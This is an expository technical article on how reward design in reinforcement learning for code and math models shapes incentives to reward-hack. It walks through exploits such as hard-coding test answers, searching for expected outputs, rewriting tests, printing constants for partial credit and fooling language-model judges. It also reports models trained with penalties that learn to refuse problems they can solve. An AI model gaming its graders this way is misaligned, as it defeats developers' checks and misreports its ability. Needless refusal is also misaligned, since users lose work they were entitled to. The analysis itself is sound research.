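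A model that planned all four attempts in advance would also include the exploit. Four honest attempts succeed at least once 46.9% of the time, and replacing one with the exploit raises this to 49.4%. The order of the attempts doesn't change that probability, but starting with honest ones saves effort because the first honest attempt is the most likely to succeed. We might therefore expect exploits to come late, after the model has tried the obvious approaches.

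The example leaves out what the model learns from a failing test. If the feedback shows a small bug, the next honest attempt could be more likely to succeed than the first, and the model would have no reason to switch. The danger is greatest when failures show that an approach isn't working but not how to fix it. In the extreme case, no honest program can pass, as in the benchmarks of deliberately impossible tasks that a later section describes.

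### Why developers give nothing for a near miss

One reason developers still use the all-tests-pass reward despite these incentives is that it matches what they want from the finished product. A software repair that breaks one existing feature may be useless to its maintainers, however many tests it passes. Together AI, which worked with the research group Agentica on DeepCoder, describes the same rule for DeepSWE, an agent that repairs software. The agent gets a positive reward if the changed code passes all of the project's automated tests, and zero if it fails any of them.

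According to Bansal (2025), in *DeepCoder-14B*, the DeepCoder team also worried that partial rewards could lead to reward hacking, so it required a program to pass every sampled test. For problems with many tests, it used the 15 with the most complex inputs. According to VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model*, the strict reward and good training problems were meant to prevent shortcuts such as printing memorized answers to public tests or handling simple edge cases without solving the main problem.

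This reasoning is sound for exploits that pass only some of the tests. Suppose three of the 15 scored tests also appear as examples in the problem statement. A program that prints those three answers earns 0.2 under a pass-rate reward and nothing under DeepCoder's. If the model's honest programs rarely pass any tests, training could strongly favor the guaranteed 0.2. But an exploit that passes all 15 tests earns full reward under either rule, and its advantage over an unfinished honest program is larger under DeepCoder's. An honest program that passes 12 tests would earn 0.8 under the pass-rate reward and 0 under DeepCoder's. VentureBeat's claim that DeepCoder's reward "prevents" these tricks is therefore too strong.

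Choosing different tests can also keep some wrong programs from earning partial reward. In the circle puzzle, the doubling program passes half of the ten tests because half of them use small values of $n$. If the developer scored only the tests for $n = 6$ to $n = 10$, it would earn nothing even under a pass-rate reward. Keeping the public examples out of the scored tests has a similar effect on programs that memorize the answers to those examples. *X-Coder* reports a manual inspection of 700 of its trained model's programs, 60 of which contained a hacking pattern. Fifty-six of these hard-coded the sample inputs and outputs, and four gave a constant or degenerate guess. Fifty-nine of the 60 failed all the hidden tests, so if those tests had determined the score, they would have earned nothing under either a pass-rate reward or one that requires every test to pass. The one that passed also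 contained a correct general algorithm.

*Agnostics* (2025), a project on training models to write code in any programming language, provides more direct evidence that models abuse some kinds of partial credit. It tried giving a reward of 0.2 to programs that ran without an error but produced a wrong answer, while full solutions earned 1. During training, the average reward from partial credit grew faster than the average reward from full solutions. The models often wrote that they were producing a "draft" and then output a program that ignored the problem, for instance by always printing "0". They ended up solving fewer problems than the baseline model.

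The draft strategy carries little risk because it earns 0.2 almost every time. Suppose an honest attempt passes with probability $p$, crashes or runs out of time with probability $c$, and otherwise gives a wrong answer without an error. Its expected reward is $p + 0.2(1-p-c)$, which is greater than 0.2 only if $p$ is greater than $c/4$. If 40% of honest attempts crash or run out of time, the model has to solve the problem more than 10% of the time for honest attempts to earn more on average than the draft strategy. The all-tests-pass reward removes this incentive, since a program that prints "0" earns nothing. Exploits that pass every test are still possible, and they may be rarer but earn much more.

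The *Agnostics* result is weaker evidence against the pass-rate reward, because the 0.2 was a flat reward for running cleanly, regardless of how many tests the program passed. But the number of tests passed can also be misleading. Li and colleagues describe a problem in which one program used a slow method based on dividing very large numbers and passed 84% of the tests before running out of time. Another program was closer to the correct solution but passed fewer tests because of a logic error. A pass-rate reward favors the first program, which has to be rewritten, over the second, which needs only a small fix. The all-tests-pass reward gives both programs 0, so it doesn't push the model towards the wrong method. In their controlled comparison, which the next section covers, pass-rate rewards did not reliably produce better models.

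The case for partial credit is that strict scoring gives a weak model almost nothing to learn from. In *SecureCodeRL*, Sijwali and Saha (2026) tested an open model whose programs had valid syntax 83.4% of the time but passed all the tests on only 14.3% of problems. Across their tests, about 60% of failures gave the wrong output and about 25% printed nothing, sometimes because the program computed a value and never printed it. The all-tests-pass reward gives a program with that small omission the same 0 as one with a syntax error. If all the rollouts on a problem fail, they all get 0, and the reward doesn't distinguish the better ones. For a model at $s = 0.5$ on ten independent tests, this would happen to about 98% of groups of 16 rollouts.

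Sijwali and Saha instead give a program 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 if it also runs without an error and 0.6 if it also prints any output. They spread the last 0.4 over the tests. A program that prints a fixed "0" would earn at least 0.6, three times what it earned in the *Agnostics* experiment. There is little evidence that this helps. In a trial on 20 problems, their best model passed at least one test on only one problem, and the other models passed no tests. They describe the trial as a pilot and did not train a model for comparison with a reward that requires every test to pass.

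### Every passing program scores the same

In the circle puzzle, the hard-coded table earned the same reward as the correct formula. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) analyzes how such ties affect training. Any policy that produces only passing outputs has an expected reward of 1, so always writing the same passing program earns as much as writing many different ones. There are infinitely many such policies, and expected reward alone gives no reason to prefer one to another.

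Dymetman is concerned with the loss of variety in trained models, but the same argument applies to exploits. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tests this with an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must write an expression that reaches a target number. The model can solve the puzzle, change the numbers or the target to make it trivial, or rewrite the test so that it always passes. The researchers compute a proxy reward, which depends on whether the test passes, and a true reward, which depends on whether the expression solves the original problem. Training uses only the proxy, so a rewritten test earns the same reward of 1 as a correct expression.

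This indifference is consistent with the break-even rule because Dymetman compares finished outputs, while the rule applies to strategies that might fail. A model that could always produce a passing program honestly would gain nothing by switching to an exploit. On a hard problem, a model can choose a strategy but can't guarantee that it will pass, so the strategy that passes more often earns more reward on average.

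Some developers add a second term to the training objective, which can break the tie. The term is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the original model. If $a(y)$ is the original model's probability of producing output $y$ and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best policy produces $y$ with probability proportional to

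$$a(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

Every passing output gets the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$, so any two passing outputs keep their relative probabilities from the original model. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the policy approaches the original model with failing outputs removed.

This favors honest programs only if the original model mostly passes tests honestly. In the earlier coding problem, an honest attempt passes every test 0.2% of the time and an exploit does so 5% of the time. If the original model tries the exploit once in a hundred attempts, removing the failures raises the share of exploits from 1% of all attempts to about 20% of the remaining programs. This is still far from a policy that always exploits.

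Dymetman argues that real training may not reach even this outcome, because a model usually can't represent the ideal policy exactly. He gives a toy example with five possible outputs, three of which pass. One candidate policy passes 93% of the time and keeps the three passing outputs in their original proportions. Another passes 98% of the time but produces a single output 88% of the time. The second policy is better when the penalty is weak enough, which from his numbers means $\beta$ below about 0.064. If the dominant output is an exploit, the second policy passes five percentage points more often but loses most of the legitimate solutions.

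DeepCoder's developers removed the KL penalty. Agentica explains that the model then no longer had to stay close to the original one, and that training was faster because the system didn't have to compute the original model's probabilities. The penalty is also the only part of Dymetman's objective that can score one passing program above another. Without it, DeepCoder's training objective scored a general solution the same as any other program that passed the sampled tests.

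## Rewards equal to the share of tests passed

Because the pass-rate reward is a straight line in the number of tests passed, its average depends only on how often the model passes each test. If a problem has $K$ tests and $q_i$ is the probability of passing test $i$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} q_i.$$

The average reward depends only on the average share of tests passed, not on whether the tests pass independently, in groups or all together. The steady and erratic models in the previous section both pass eight tests out of ten on average, so both earn an average reward of 0.8.

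Suppose the honest attempt passes a share $f$ of the tests on average, and a failed gamble passes none. By the break-even rule, the gamble is worthwhile only if it succeeds with probability greater than $f$. This threshold is higher than the honest attempt's chance of a perfect score, which is close to zero on a hard problem.

This reward protects against gambles only if the honest attempt passes some tests. In the 6-of-10 example, the break-even probability was 60%. If the honest programs that fell short had passed no tests instead of six, the break-even probability would have been 0.2%, the same as under the all-tests-pass reward. Honest attempts can easily fail every test when the tests share a prerequisite. For example, if a change stops a software project from compiling, every test fails, however good the rest of the change is.

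### When a failed gamble keeps some credit

A failed gamble may still pass some tests. If it earns $l$ on average, the break-even condition becomes

$$p > \frac{f-l}{1-l}.$$

For an honest attempt that passes 60% of the tests, the break-even probability falls quickly as $l$ rises.

| Share of tests a failed gamble still passes | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 33% |
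| 0.5 | 20% |
| 0.6 | 0% |

An agent can often reach the case in the last row by doing the honest work first. Suppose it has written a program that passes six of ten tests, and it can still run a few commands. It searches the file system for the expected outputs. If it finds them, it passes all ten tests, and if it doesn't, it submits the program it already has. The search can't lower its reward, so it is worthwhile if it has any chance of success, unless the agent has a better use for those commands.

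Honest debugging might earn more than the search. If the search works 5% of the time, it adds 0.02 to the expected pass-rate reward, because success raises the score only from 0.6 to 1. A 30% chance of getting one more test to pass adds 0.03. Under the all-tests-pass reward, a seventh passing test adds nothing and the search adds about 0.05. The pass-rate reward therefore still gives a multi-step agent a reason to keep working honestly, but a much weaker one than the 60% figure suggests.

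An agent that can see the expected outputs can hard-code them without relying on luck. Each special case it adds for a failing test raises the reward by $1/K$. If the agent hard-coded three of the four missing answers, the program in the example would score 0.9 under the pass-rate reward but still 0 under the strict one. Training on the pass-rate reward can thus reinforce hard-coding one test at a time.

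### Giving harder tests more weight

Some developers don't count every test equally. Li and colleagues describe the code reward for MiMo, a reasoning model from Xiaomi, which groups tests by difficulty and amounts to a weighted sum of the tests passed. If $s_k$ is 1 when the program passes test $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is the weight of that test, such a reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

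Suppose ten tests include four easy ones with a weight of 1, three medium ones with a weight of 2, and three hard ones with a weight of 4. If programs pass the easier tests first, the reward rises slowly at the start and steeply at the end.

| Tests passed, easiest first | Equal weights | Weights of 1, 2 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |

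This curve is convex in the number of tests passed. For a program that passes the six easiest tests, the weights lower the break-even probability from 60% to 36%. They also raise the value of hard-coding the answer to one hard test from 0.10 to 0.18. A developer who put all the weight on the hardest test would have a pass-or-fail reward again.

However, the reward is still linear in the result of each test. The convexity comes from the order in which programs pass the tests. A program that passed the hard tests but failed the easy ones would score above the straight line.

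### Credit for a program that ignores the problem

A reward that strongly discourages gambles can also discourage honest attempts. If a model can safely get some credit without working on the problem, trying to solve it is the risky choice.

The *Agnostics* experiment with a credit of 0.2 for running without an error shows how this can happen. The project trained Qwen3 4B, a small open model from Alibaba, to write Lua programs for 5,369 competitive programming problems. Its standard setting was 32 programs per problem. Two runs added the 0.2 credit to the project's usual reward for passing every test. The scores below are percentages of programs that passed every test.

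| Training reward | Benchmark based on LiveCodeBench | Held-out Codeforces problems |
|---|---|---|
| All tests or nothing | 23.00 | 24.76 |
| With 0.2 for running cleanly, first run | 18.57 | 13.33 |
| With 0.2 for running cleanly, second run | 20.16 | 15.62 |

The first column is weak evidence because the difference could partly be ordinary variation between runs. Two other runs with the same group size and sampling temperature but no added credit scored 19.87 and 21.58 on that benchmark. The gap of 9 to 11 points on the Codeforces problems is stronger evidence, although that set has only 105 problems. The researchers saw the programs that print a constant in the outputs they inspected but did not count them, so their share is unknown.

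They also tried rewarding programs that passed only the public tests, which appear in the problem statement. Models were again very likely to exploit this reward, for instance by hard-coding the answers to those tests.

The previous section's calculation of when giving up pays works for any credit $b$. If an honest attempt solves the problem with probability $p$ and ends in an error with probability $c$, giving up has the higher expected reward when

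$$p + b(1-p-c) < b, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p < \frac{b}{1-b}\,c.$$

The factor multiplying $c$ is a quarter at $b = 0.2$, a ninth at 0.1 and 1 at 0.5.

Under the ordinary pass-rate reward, a program that always prints "no" earns 0.5 on a yes-or-no problem if half the tests expect each answer, even without special credit for clean runs. Suppose a wrong program that doesn't crash also passes half the tests. An honest attempt then earns more on average than always printing "no" only if the model solves the problem more often than its program crashes. In the circle puzzle, all ten answers are different, so a program that always prints the same answer passes at most one test.

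Sijwali and Saha's staged score gives 0.6 for any printed output, and an honest program can fall below that in several ways. A syntax error costs it 0.6, a crash costs 0.4, and printing nothing costs 0.2. Let $e$, $a$ and $n$ be the probabilities of these failures, and let $S$ be the average share of tests passed over all attempts. The expected score is

$$0.6 - 0.6e - 0.4a - 0.2n + 0.4S,$$

so an honest attempt beats printing a constant only if

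$$S > 1.5e + a + 0.5n.$$

The 1.3-billion-parameter model they trained wrote valid syntax for only 45% of prompts before reinforcement learning. With $e = 0.55$, its honest attempts would have to pass more than 82% of tests on average to score higher than printing a constant. That is impossible because the 55% with syntax errors pass none, so printing a constant has a much higher expected score.

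The same stages do discourage destructive gambles. An honest program that passes six of ten tests scores 0.84. If a failed gamble crashes, it scores 0.2, so gambling must succeed 80% of the time to break even, compared with 60% under the plain pass-rate reward. The score is roughly concave, rising steeply with the first signs of progress and slowly after that, so it favors all safe outputs, including useless ones.

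The pilot doesn't show whether the models learned to collect this credit. The total reward was 0.6 times the functional score plus 0.4 times a security score, and every program got the full security score. The starting model's reported average total is 0.40, but 45% of its programs were valid, so the staged score should have brought the average to at least 0.45. The published averages therefore appear to use a different functional score. Training didn't reliably improve syntax, since the share of valid programs rose to 60% in one variant but fell to 15% and 25% in two others.

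*Agnostics* shows in a Fortran experiment that even a very weak model can learn from a reward given only for passing every test. Only 0.09% of the untrained 4B model's programs passed every test, in a sample as large as that of a training run. At 128 programs per update, that is about one correct program every nine updates. Training with this reward and a paragraph of Fortran advice in the prompt still raised the model's score on the LiveCodeBench-based benchmark from about 0 to 15%.

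With a success rate of 0.09% and a credit of 0.2, giving up would have been the better choice if more than 0.36% of honest programs ended in an error. A model new to Fortran almost certainly makes errors more often than that. But strict rewards don't always get a weak model to start learning. The same training failed to improve two smaller models, Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B, perhaps because the problems were too difficult for them.

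### Whether partial credit trains better models

The most careful comparison of the two rewards is by Li and colleagues (May 2026). They trained three models on 3,521 programming problems from LeetCode and LiveCodeBench and tested them on 403 others. The two runs in each pair differed only in the reward.

Most of the runs used GRPO. One pair used RLOO, a related algorithm that compares each rollout's reward with the average of the others but doesn't divide by the spread of the rewards. In the table, pass@1 is the percentage chance that one program passes every test, and pass@16 is the chance that at least one of 16 does.

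| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, all-tests-pass | Pass@1, pass-rate | Pass@16, all-tests-pass | Pass@16, pass-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

For a single program, the rewards gave nearly the same result except with Qwen3-4B, where the strict reward was 2.2 points better. Over 16 programs, the strict reward was about two points better in all four comparisons.

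These gaps are small. In the first comparison, 15 test problems were solved only by the model trained on the strict reward and 8 only by the one trained on the pass rate. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. The gaps all favor the strict reward, which makes a real difference more likely, but the safer conclusion is that partial credit didn't help.

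With GRPO, the DeepSeek model improved faster at first on the pass-rate reward than on the strict reward, but the advantage faded. Li and colleagues tried to keep that benefit by using the pass-rate reward for the first 256 of the 768 updates and the strict reward for the rest. This reached 40.6% on pass@1 and 57.8% on pass@16, almost the same as the strict reward alone. They also tried weighting the tests by difficulty, which they estimated with three models because MiMo's exact method was not public. That version reached 40.4% on pass@1 and 55.3% on pass@16.

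Switching rewards partway through training also changes the incentive to gamble. In the 6-of-10 example, the break-even probability would be 60% before the switch and 0.2% after it. An exploit with little expected benefit before the switch could then become the model's best strategy.

To find out why the model learned so little from partial credit, the researchers took an early version of it and 392 problems on which none of its 16 programs passed every test. A stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, supplied a correct solution to each problem. The researchers then applied one small training step based on the 16 programs and measured whether the correct solution became more likely.

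The strict reward has no effect on such problems. The pass-rate reward changed the model but barely affected the probability of the correct solution. When the researchers added a correct program to the group, that probability rose noticeably under either reward.

Part of the explanation is that programs with similar scores can be very different distances from a solution. The researchers had DeepSeek-R1 compare each failed program with the correct one. They counted a program as helpful if a small fix would probably repair it, and as harmful if it used the wrong algorithm, was far too slow or relied on a heuristic that only suited the tests. On 225 of the 392 problems (57%), the pass-rate reward pushed the model towards at least one harmful program and away from at least one helpful one.

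That figure depends heavily on the judge and its instructions. It was 22% to 27% with GPT-5.4 in place of DeepSeek-R1, and stricter instructions lowered DeepSeek-R1's figure to 22%. A second measure varied less. On problems with both kinds of program, the highest-scoring harmful program outscored the highest-scoring helpful one 29% to 37% of the time, whichever judge and instructions the researchers used.

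The previous section's slow program, which passed 84% of its tests, shows how this can hold a model back. Suppose a model can reliably write such a program but could instead try the proper method, which would pass every test if the model got the details right and 30% of them if it didn't. By the break-even rule, switching raises the expected reward only if the proper method succeeds more than 77% of the time.

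The same rule applies to legitimate long shots and exploits, so a reward that discourages one also discourages the other. This might help explain the pass@16 results, though the experiments don't test it. A model that no longer tried long shots would lose little with one try and more with 16.

Other developers still favor graded rewards, mostly to get training started. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes training runs on one or a few GPUs. When the reward stays at zero, Verma recommends first checking that the code that extracts the model's answer works, then using supervised training on worked examples, and then giving partial credit. *X-Coder* uses a graded reward in the expectation that training will converge faster than with an all-or-nothing one.

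This advice is compatible with the controlled comparison, which also found faster early learning with GRPO. *X-Coder*'s 7B model trained for only 270 reinforcement learning updates. A run that short might end while partial credit is still an advantage, although the two projects are hard to compare because they differ in batch size and starting model.

When a model learns to exploit a reward with several components, Verma's next step is to withhold credit for the other components until the answer is correct. The model then gets no credit for giving up, but the reward again jumps at full correctness, which restores the incentive to gamble.

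### How often models exploit a pass-rate reward

Li and colleagues measured how well the models programmed, but not how often they exploited the grader. The models also had few opportunities to exploit it, since they wrote one program from a problem statement and had no access to the test files. The similar scores therefore don't show that the two rewards would produce equally honest agents in a software project. The researchers leave that setting for future work.

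*X-Coder* comes closer to measuring an exploit rate. It inspected 700 programs and found a hacking pattern in 60 of them (8.6%). Most of the 60 hard-coded the sample answers and failed the hidden tests, so they are more like the drafts in *Agnostics* than gambles for full reward.

The details of the reward may have encouraged this. *X-Coder* gives −2 if there is no code or the code doesn't compile, 0 if the program compiles but passes no tests, and otherwise five times the share of tests passed. The penalty affects the incentive, but multiplying by five doesn't. If a fraction $c$ of honest attempts produce no code that compiles, their average reward is $5S - 2c$. A program that compiles and prints a constant earns at least 0, so honest attempts earn more on average only if $S$ is greater than $0.4c$. With a 30% failure rate, they would have to pass more than 12% of tests on average. Hard-coding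 the sample answers raises this threshold if the samples are among the scored tests.

The penalty also makes some gambles less attractive. If an honest program passes 60% of its tests, a gamble that fails by not compiling must succeed 71% of the time to break even, up from 60% without the penalty.

On a benchmark of programming problems, failures where the model ran out of space before finishing its code fell from about 22 to 12 during reinforcement learning, as the penalty would encourage. Failures from syntax errors rose from none to about 8, although the penalty should have discouraged those too.

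The 8.6% figure can't show whether the pass-rate reward made hard-coding more or less common without a matching count from the same model trained on the all-tests-pass reward. The break-even rule predicts fewer low-effort partial exploits under the all-tests-pass reward and more attempts at exploits that pass every test, so a useful comparison would have to count the two separately.

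## Rewards for matching the reference answer in mathematics

Math problems rarely come with a measure of partial success like the share of tests passed in coding. Under the exact-match reward, a rollout with 19 correct steps and one error that makes the final answer wrong earns 0, the same as an empty response.

### Extracting and comparing answers

To score a rollout, a checker finds the answer, usually in a marked box or after a set phrase. It then removes differences that don't matter, such as extra spaces, and compares the result with the reference. Some checkers require identical text, while others accept numbers within a small tolerance or use algebra software to match equivalent answers such as 1/2 and 0.5.

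*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested four checkers on nearly 5,000 reference answers that had been rewritten without changing their meaning. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two of the checkers were configurations of the same library, yet they disagreed on about half of the pairs of reference answers and rewrites. Most of their errors came from spaces and punctuation, and they could reject a correct expression just because a period followed it.

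Models don't vary their answers the way Xin did, so these are not error rates in training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies, some of which used real model outputs. It reports that rule-based math checkers are right at least 99% of the time when they accept an answer, but accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average. In one audit it cites, 38.5% of about 226,000 rejected responses were correct. *TinyV* (2025) traces rejections of correct answers mainly to ordinary words in the response or the reference, and *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found these rejections a particular problem with stronger models.

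### A chain of steps

If a solution takes $n$ steps instead of the four in the earlier example, the expected reward is $s^n$, where $s$ is again the chance of getting each step right. This is convex in $s$, like the all-tests-pass reward with $n$ independent tests.

| Steps | $s = 0.90$ | $s = 0.95$ | $s = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.82 |
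| 40 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.67 |

On a 20-step problem, a model with $s = 0.9$ gets 18 steps right on average but earns an average reward of 0.12. In coding, a developer who dislikes this curve can switch to the pass-rate reward, because the grader already counts how many tests passed. An exact-match checker doesn't count correct steps, so the developer would need another way to grade the reasoning, such as a rubric.

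The share of correct steps is also idealized. Real models correct some of their mistakes, which raises their chance of success above $s^n$, and two mistakes can cancel out. Gupta and Joshi point out that a correct answer reached through flawed steps counts as a checker error if the developer wanted valid reasoning, but not if they only wanted the answer. The reward is convex only in the unobserved share of correct steps and, like any two-valued reward, is linear in the chance of success.

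### Guesses, patterns and faulty checkers

A random guess is right with probability 1/4 on a four-choice question and 1/1,000 when the answer is an integer from 0 to 999. For a model with $s = 0.9$, guessing is more likely to be right than a full derivation if the derivation takes at least 14 steps for the four-choice question, or at least 66 for the integer.

The model can work on the derivation first and guess if it gets stuck. Because there is no partial credit to lose, guessing can't lower its reward. If all 16 rollouts on a four-option multiple-choice problem end in a blind guess, the chance that at least one is right is 99%, compared with 1.6% for a problem with a three-digit answer. When a guess is right, training reinforces whatever reasoning came before it.

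A pattern inferred without proof is a better gamble, because it replaces many fairly reliable steps with one unreliable leap. If the leap skips $k$ steps and is right with probability $a$, it raises the expected reward when

$$a > s^k.$$

Suppose the full derivation for the circle puzzle takes 20 steps, while the polynomial shortcut takes five plus a guess, correct in this case, that the formula has degree four. At $s = 0.9$, the shortcut is more likely to reach the right answer if the guess has more than a 21% chance of being right. At $s = 0.99$, the guess needs more than an 86% chance. Guessing that the counts keep doubling gives the wrong answer for 20 points, but would have earned full reward if the problem had asked about five.

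The other kind of gamble depends on a faulty checker. One of Xin's four checkers accepts numbers within one part in 10,000 of the reference. It rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the reference was 10,000 or more. The other three checkers rejected all the off-by-one answers. In the circle puzzle, 24 points give 10,903 regions, and the faulty checker would also accept 10,902. For a reference near one million, it would accept any answer within 100, so a good numerical estimate could replace an exact count.

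Language-model checkers wrongly accept answers more often than rule-based checkers. On a benchmark of 500 math problems, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, found that a rule-based checker rejected a correct answer on 10.4% of problems and never accepted a wrong one. A language-model checker rejected a correct answer on 16.2% of problems and accepted a wrong one on 33.6%. These are percentages of all 500 problems, so the language-model checker must have accepted more than 33.6% of the wrong answers.

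Some of these errors are easy to trigger. Gupta and Joshi cite tests in which the response was only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase, with no solution. Llama-3-70B marked these responses correct 80.6% of the time on average, and OpenAI's o1 did so 6.0% of the time. In one training run against such a judge, 94% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". By then, this output carried little risk because it worked nearly every time.

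An experiment by Egashira and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi also describe, fits the break-even rule well. Egashira's team made a checker for arithmetic tasks accept any response with a certain feature. When the feature was the word "python", the model's true accuracy fell to 0.6%, against 85.6% with a clean checker. When a feature earned the reward only half the time, the model didn't exploit it. A model that can learn to solve most of the tasks earns more reward by solving them than by relying on such a feature.

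Errors that the model can't steer have no such effect. Cai and colleagues model a checker that accepts wrong answers with probability $\rho_0$ and rejects correct ones with probability $\rho_1$, whatever they look like. An attempt that is right with probability $p$ then earns an average of

$$\rho_0 + (1-\rho_0-\rho_1)\,p.$$

As long as the two error rates add up to less than 1, the expected reward rises linearly with $p$, so the attempt more likely to be right still earns more on average. With a rule-based checker that the model can't access, guesses and unproved patterns are probably the more common gambles.

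### Guessing and hallucination

A stuck model could also write "I don't know", but exact match gives that the same score as a blank answer, so by the break-even rule any guess with some chance of being right is better. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove this for right-or-wrong grading in general, whatever the model believes about the answer. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine grade this way, including two in mathematics and the software benchmark SWE-bench.

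Kalai and colleagues use binary scoring to explain why hallucinations, which they define as plausible falsehoods, persist. In their account, hallucinations first arise when a model learns to predict text. It produces some false statements even if the training text contains no errors, because it can't always distinguish true statements from plausible false ones. Later training doesn't remove them, because developers optimize for benchmarks on which a model that always guesses beats an otherwise identical model that admits doubt. The argument is mostly about benchmarks, but exact-match training applies the same scoring directly to the model.

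Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, analyze training with a reward of 1 or 0. When the chance $p$ of a correct answer is small, the learning signal is nearly always zero but occasionally spikes. In their model, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ times its mean, or about ten times the mean at $p = 1\%$. The variance is proportional to $p(1-p)$ and shrinks as $p$ approaches zero, so their description of it as extremely high is true only relative to the mean.

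They also argue that a model must keep its outputs varied to find rare correct answers, and that this variety makes wrong answers more likely. This is closer to an assumption than a theorem, since the reward doesn't force the model to keep exploring. Their last result is better supported. If a model always gives the same wrong answer, training doesn't make that answer less likely, because every rollout earns 0. Penalizing the answer wouldn't help, since every rollout would then earn the same negative reward.

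Li and Ng compared twelve models in six groups and found more hallucination after large-scale reinforcement learning or training on long worked solutions. Several of the models had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. The three benchmarks tested general truthfulness and factual knowledge. Neither paper measures how often models guess the answers to math problems.

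### Charging for wrong answers

The usual remedy is to subtract points for errors, as the American Mathematics Competitions have done to discourage guessing, either directly or by giving some credit for a blank. If a wrong answer costs $c$, an attempt that is right with probability $p$ has an expected reward of

$$p - c(1-p) = (1+c)\,p - c.$$

As with the earlier penalty on every failure, this doesn't change which of two attempts is better. What changes is the comparison with "I don't know", which still earns 0 and is now the best choice when

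$$p < \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

The threshold is 50% at $c = 1$ and 75% at $c = 3$. The chances of success in this table are invented.

| Attempt | Chance of success | $c = 0$ | $c = 1$ | $c = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivation, easy problem | 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Derivation, medium problem | 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Unproved pattern, hard problem | 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 |
| Derivation, hard problem | 12% | 0.12 | −0.76 | −2.52 |
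| "I don't know" | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the hard problem, relying on the unproved pattern has a higher expected reward than the honest derivation at any penalty. The penalty removes the incentive to rely on the pattern only by making it better to give up than to try either approach. An exploit that works 80% of the time would still be worth using at $c = 3$.

Kalai and colleagues suggest stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question. The model should answer only if its confidence is above $t$, and it loses $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. They give the penalty for $t = 0.75$ as 2, but their formula gives 3. For $t = 0.9$, the penalty is 9.

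Penalties this large need an accurate checker. Suppose a model is always right, but the checker accepts only 86% of correct answers, the low end of the averages above. At $c = 9$, answering earns an average of $0.86 - 9 \times 0.14$, or −0.40, so the model would score higher by refusing every problem.

### When training teaches the model to refuse

Even with an accurate checker, training may not find the policy that is optimal under the formula. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on GSM8K, which contains grade-school math word problems. A correct answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0 and anything else earned $-c$. When the untrained model answered, it was right 70.1% of the time. At that accuracy, always answering and always saying "I don't know" earn the same average reward when $c = 2.34$, and the researchers chose penalties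 above and below this value.

| Penalty | Accuracy at which answering pays | Held-out problems refused after 100 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.38 | 90% | 99% or more (two runs) |

At a penalty of 2.93, the model started below the required accuracy, but training raised its accuracy past 75% within 40 updates, before it began refusing most problems. At 9.38, accuracy reached only 80% in one run and 77% in the other before the model stopped answering. Both models refused even the problems that the original model had solved in all eight attempts.

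A model that applied the formula to each problem separately would have kept answering those. At the two lowest penalties, the models made the opposite error, answering most of the problems where their chances had been below the threshold. They seem to have learned something close to a single policy for the whole problem set. The experiment used one small model and one or two runs per penalty, so the exact boundary is uncertain.

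Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, found a similar collapse on short factual questions. They mixed questions that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could answer with others it mostly couldn't, so that answering everything lost points on average. On 500 of the easier questions, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten updates in all three runs. When they forced the model to answer these questions, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control, they removed the reward signal from the harder questions, and the model kept answering the easier ones.

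They attribute this to the model using some of the same weights to decide whether to answer different questions, so penalties on the hard questions also make it less willing to answer the easy ones. If it answers with probability $a$, the gradient from the reward is proportional to $a(1-a)$, which almost vanishes when $a$ is close to zero. The gradient from the KL penalty, which draws the model back towards its original behavior, shrinks by the same factor. The average reward rises from a negative value towards zero during the collapse, so a developer who watches only the average reward sees an improvement. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast and recovered only after more than 6,000 updates.

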